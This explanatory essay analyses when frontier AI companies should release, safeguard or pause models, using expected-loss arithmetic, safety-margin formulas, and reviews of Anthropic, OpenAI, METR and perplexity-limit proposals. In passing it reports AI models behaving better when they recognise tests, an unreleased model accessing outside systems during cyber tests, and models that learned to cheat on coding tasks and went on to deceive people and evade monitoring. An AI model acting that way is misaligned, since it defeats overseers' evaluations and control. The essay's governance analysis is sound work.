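Suppose having the AI model available for the next four months is worth $2 billion and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The company should then release the model only if p, the probability that releasing it causes the disaster, is below 0.2%. Putting a price on a disaster is contentious, but any limit on p implies one.

### Why the spread matters

When p is itself uncertain, the rule needs its mean, because the expected loss is proportional to p. Forecasters usually give a median and a range, and the mean can be much higher than the median. Take a median of 0.1% with a 90% range that runs tenfold either way, from 0.01% to 1%. If p is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, then

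mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of p. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, so σ is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. The mean is then 2.66 times the median, or about 0.27%. The median meets the 0.2% limit and the mean breaks it.

| 90% range around a median of 0.1% | Mean | Chance that p is above 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold either way | 0.12% | 15% |
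| Tenfold either way | 0.27% | 31% |
| Thirtyfold either way | 0.8% | 37% |

In the tenfold case, p is probably below the limit, but the company should still wait because the less likely values of p are so much larger.

The mean risk estimate depends mostly on the upper tail, the part of the range people know least about. In the second biology survey, the median forecaster put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and a quarter gave 1% or more. The mean of those answers must be at least about 0.33%. One answer of 20% among the 77 forecasters would add another quarter of a percentage point, so a company could change the result a lot by inviting one more pessimist.

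Company rules are mostly based on capabilities instead of this calculation. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such rules are easier to apply, but they still depend on a risk estimate, because developers have to decide which capabilities are too risky.

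### Waiting for another test

A company that fails the expected-loss test today may pass it after learning more. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the risk is 1% and a 75% chance that it is 0.02%. The mean risk is 0.265%, which fails the test, so the company holds the model back and gains nothing. With a perfect measurement of the risk, it could release the model in the lower-risk case, where the $2 billion benefit exceeds the expected loss by $1.8 billion. Because that case has a 75% chance, the measurement is worth up to $1.35 billion. If measuring takes one of the four months, the benefit and the risk both shrink by a quarter, and the measurement is worth about $1 billion.

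Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test passes 80% of safe AI models and 10% of dangerous ones. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 25% to 4%, and the mean risk falls to 0.06%, so the company can release the model. The test is worth about $0.9 billion before subtracting the cost of delay.

If the test passes 60% of dangerous AI models, the chance of danger after a pass is still 20% and the mean risk is 0.216%. The company would hold the AI model back whatever the result, so the test doesn't help it decide, even though a pass is evidence of safety. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices wasn't much more useful for this purpose, because it was too small to detect a doubling reliably. The problem gets worse when AI models recognise tests and behave better in them, because more of the dangerous ones pass.

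Waiting is also worth more when the company can't reverse a release. Model weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, but a company that runs the AI model on its own servers can limit the damage by withdrawing access when something goes wrong.

### Safety margins

Capabilities also grow between tests. If a company acts only when a test shows the dangerous level, an AI model that was just below it at one test may be well above it by the next. The trigger therefore has to sit lower:

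trigger = D / (m × 2^(t/d))

Here D is the dangerous level, t is the time between tests, d is the doubling time of the capability, and m is the factor by which measurements may be too low. With tests every four months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's latest figure for time horizons, the capability grows 2.16-fold between tests, so the trigger must be set at 1/2.16, or about 46%, of the dangerous level. If measurements may also be 2.3 times too low, as the re-analysis of METR's human completion times suggested, the trigger must be set at about 20%.

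| Time the margin must cover | Doubling time | Trigger if measurements are accurate | Trigger if they may be 2.3 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 months | 67% | 29% |
| 4 months | 3.6 months | 46% | 20% |
| 1 month | 3.6 months | 82% | 36% |
| 6 months (4 between tests, 2 to prepare safeguards) | 3.6 months | 31% | 14% |

If a time horizon of 100 hours were dangerous, a trigger set at 20% of that level would be 20 hours, which public AI models passed by November 2026. Nobody has shown that 100 hours is the dangerous level, and the formula can't determine what that level is.

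The margin also assumes smooth growth, but growth comes in jumps when new AI models are released. METR's published horizon rose about 2.5-fold from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than the 2.16-fold growth the margin allows for. Opus 4.6's figure was probably too high, but a company couldn't have counted on that.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin of this kind. The margin should allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, and they choose the size of the margin themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the code and California's AI law. OpenAI applies it to models it has released and, in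 some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the risk is that the models could get around oversight.

### Anthropic's rules and the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, whether safeguards are required depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule can require them only once someone shows that an AI model is dangerous, or until someone shows that it is safe.

Anthropic chose the second approach in May 2025. Under its policy, the third AI Safety Level (ASL-3) called for stronger protection against misuse and theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 hadn't needed ASL-3, but that the company began preparing because its next models were increasingly likely to need it. It then released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections without having established that they were necessary. Obsolete's *Anthropic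 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company calling the step "precautionary and provisional", taken because it couldn't clearly rule out the risks.

The expected-loss rule supports this, because safeguards cost much less than not releasing. Suppose they cost $50 million and would prevent 90% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. They are then worth adopting whenever p is above about 0.006%, whereas withholding the AI model was justified only above 0.2%. Evidence far too weak to justify withholding an AI model can therefore still justify adding safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says that acting early also had a practical benefit, because it let the company develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them.

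Under the policy's harshest provision, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before an AI model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced the binary trigger with more flexible responses, and that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

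*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, defends the change. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and the earlier text included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post acknowledges that many people still took the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The new version relies more on published plans, risk reports and outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July.

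The argument from competition is stronger than it may look, because p counts only the risk that a release adds. Suppose an AI model carries a 0.27% risk of disaster, but there is an 80% chance that a rival will soon release one that would cause the same disaster anyway. Releasing the model then adds only about 0.05%, well within the 0.2% limit. But every rival can make the same calculation and release its own model on the grounds that it adds very little, and the world still faces the full 0.27% risk. It may be reasonable for one company to drop a unilateral pause, but the same reasoning is a good argument for limits that bind all companies.

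### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

When a company replaces a fixed trigger with a risk report, the quality of the report's argument matters more. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report's evidence didn't adequately support this claim.

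The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the AI model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The report had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a small survey a single answer can noticeably change the result. If all 20 people in a survey say "no", the 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say "yes" is about 14%, but it rises to about 22% if one of the 20 would really have said "yes". A staff survey can't measure catastrophic risk, so neither figure is an estimate of it.

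METR's other main objection was that the report's argument covered full automation of research but left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before that point, which could also be dangerous. METR's later assessment of Anthropic seems to support this objection, since it found that the pace had roughly doubled while people were still doing part of the work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model after the release and on the absence of public reports since then that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right answer before it had strong enough evidence, and a release rule has to be judged on the evidence available at the time.

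### OpenAI's classifications and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release an AI model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

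OpenAI has also acted before it was certain. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new AI models could pose a High risk. It later warned that its Astra model might reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this in September 2026, after further tests, and Astra was the first AI model to receive that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An early warning like this gives a company time to prepare safeguards, which is the purpose of the last row of the margin table.

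The warning didn't prevent an incident during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased AI model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which an AI model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and began rewriting its rules. A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented this incident.

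OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

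Requiring a safety case for training to continue puts the burden of proof on the developer much earlier. Work can continue with extra safeguards when a model is rated High as a precaution, but an inconclusive safety case stops the training run if the company follows its own principle. A strict version of this requirement may be impossible to satisfy, because high confidence in a whole safety case requires even higher confidence in each of its parts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In practice the company will have to decide how much less rigor to accept, knowing what a pause would cost.

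### The release of Mythos-class AI models

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a company has options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By September, OpenAI's Astra had matched or beaten Mythos Preview on at least one test of exploiting software flaws.

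We can illustrate what the choice depended on with invented numbers. Suppose general use is worth $1 billion a month, and attackers with unrestricted access to such an AI model would do $10 billion of damage. Suppose also that selected defenders could fix half of the vulnerable software in two months, and that a rival will release an equivalent model in September with safeguards as good as Anthropic's. The table gives the benefit minus the damage, in billions of dollars.

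| Decision | Safeguards stop 80% of misuse | Safeguards stop 50% of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| General release in April, no safeguards | −5 | −5 |
| General release in April, with safeguards | +3 | 0 |
| Selected defenders in April, general release in June with safeguards | +2 | +0.5 |
| No release before the rival's | −2 | −5 |

In the third row, the world gets three months of general use instead of five, but attackers find only half as many flaws. If the safeguards stop 80% of misuse, $1 billion of damage remains. On these assumptions, restricting access first is better than immediate release with safeguards only if the safeguards stop less than 60% of misuse. If they stop more, the two lost months of general use are worth more than the damage avoided.

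Complete secrecy does badly in both columns because the software is still unrepaired when the rival releases its model. Waiting would do far less harm if nobody else could build such an AI model for several years. The result also depends on how much the head start helped defenders. Epoch AI had only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, but restricting access would still have kept a better tool for attacks out of general use.

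The staged release looks sensible because it kept an ability that Anthropic had measured away from attackers while defenders prepared, and it didn't require a precise estimate of the danger. The case for it would have been weaker if strong safeguards had been ready in April, and outsiders can't check whether they were.

### A limit based on perplexity

These company rules depend largely on tests that each company designs and grades itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how badly an AI model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss, which is the logarithmic score that forecasters use, averaged over every token, or piece of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically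 gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Stanciuc reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

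Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Neither essay named the first limit, and the criticism is fair until someone does.

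Loss is a useful measure because it has kept falling while AI models have reached the top scores on many other tests, and because a developer can calculate it before a model has learned to do any particular job. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

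Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the point well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, and the Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives the other figures. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| AI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
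| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all progress in that period came from work done after pretraining, so a limit on loss set just below GPT-4's level would have stopped very little of it. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and such a limit would restrict OpenAI much more now. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges it used only a small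 amount of test text.

Kaplan also worries about how developers would respond. A limit on pretraining would encourage them to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Developers could also use the time under the limit to find better training methods, then progress rapidly once the limit was lifted or someone broke it.

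Developers could also game a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. A subtler version would give each token containing the letter a probability of one in a million. If 0.3% of tokens contain it, the AI model's average loss rises by about 0.04, a fifth of the fall from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's newest AI models. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and code to find such tricks.

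A simpler problem is that loss per token isn't comparable across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's AI models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If the first uses 1.3 tokens per word and the second uses 1.6, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. A rule against releasing models with a loss below 0.8 per token would allow the first and block the second. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment wouldn't be hard.

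Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development and would also want restrictions on algorithmic progress. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, even full compliance with the limit might not prevent the outcome they fear most.

There is also no known perplexity at which models become dangerous, so a safety margin has no starting point. People can at least argue about what level of a capability such as exploiting software flaws is dangerous. But nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation. A perplexity limit is therefore more useful for gaining time than for marking where danger begins. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier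 labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Those measures bear more directly on the danger, but companies would have to give outsiders access to verify them.

### Triggering too early or too late

A trigger that comes too early costs revenue, delays useful work such as repairing software, and may give a less careful company the lead. If it happens often enough, people also stop believing in the rule. A trigger that comes too late can allow harm that nobody can undo. Let E be the cost of acting too early, L the cost of acting too late, and q the chance that the AI model is already past the dangerous level. Acting is better when qL is greater than (1 − q)E, which means when

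q > E/(E + L).

This determines how large the safety margin should be. The factor of 2.3 corresponds to the usual difference between people's completion times, so it is better to treat it as one standard deviation of the measurement error than as the maximum. The error would then exceed this factor in the dangerous direction about 16% of the time. The next table assumes tests every four months and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Its last column shows the time between an AI model reaching the trigger and reaching the dangerous level if the measurements are accurate.

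| Cost of acting too late, relative to too early | Acceptable chance of being late | Trigger as a share of the dangerous level | Months before the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 46% | 4 |
| 5 times | 17% | 21% | 8 |
| 20 times | 5% | 12% | 11 |
| 100 times | 1% | 7% | 14 |

The 20% trigger is therefore about right for someone who thinks acting too late is five times as bad as acting too early. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad would act only six months sooner, because with exponential growth, a large difference in level corresponds to a short difference in time. People who disagree greatly about how bad a disaster would be can still roughly agree on when to act, if they agree on what level is dangerous. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the six-month difference would grow to nearly a year.

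Different actions should also have different triggers. Stronger safeguards are a small burden, so the ratio of L to E is high and a company should adopt them early, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A pause is a much larger burden and should require stronger evidence. If a policy uses the same threshold for both, the company will either add safeguards too late or have to pause so early that it abandons the commitment.

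The company choosing the trigger bears most of the lost revenue when it acts too early, while other people suffer most of the damage when it acts too late. Its own ratio of L to E is therefore lower than society's, so even an honest company that follows the formula will tend to set the trigger too high. Outside reviewers can correct for this only if they see the evidence in time and someone is required to act on their findings. METR told Anthropic that the case for Opus 4.6 was inadequate, but the model was already on sale by then.
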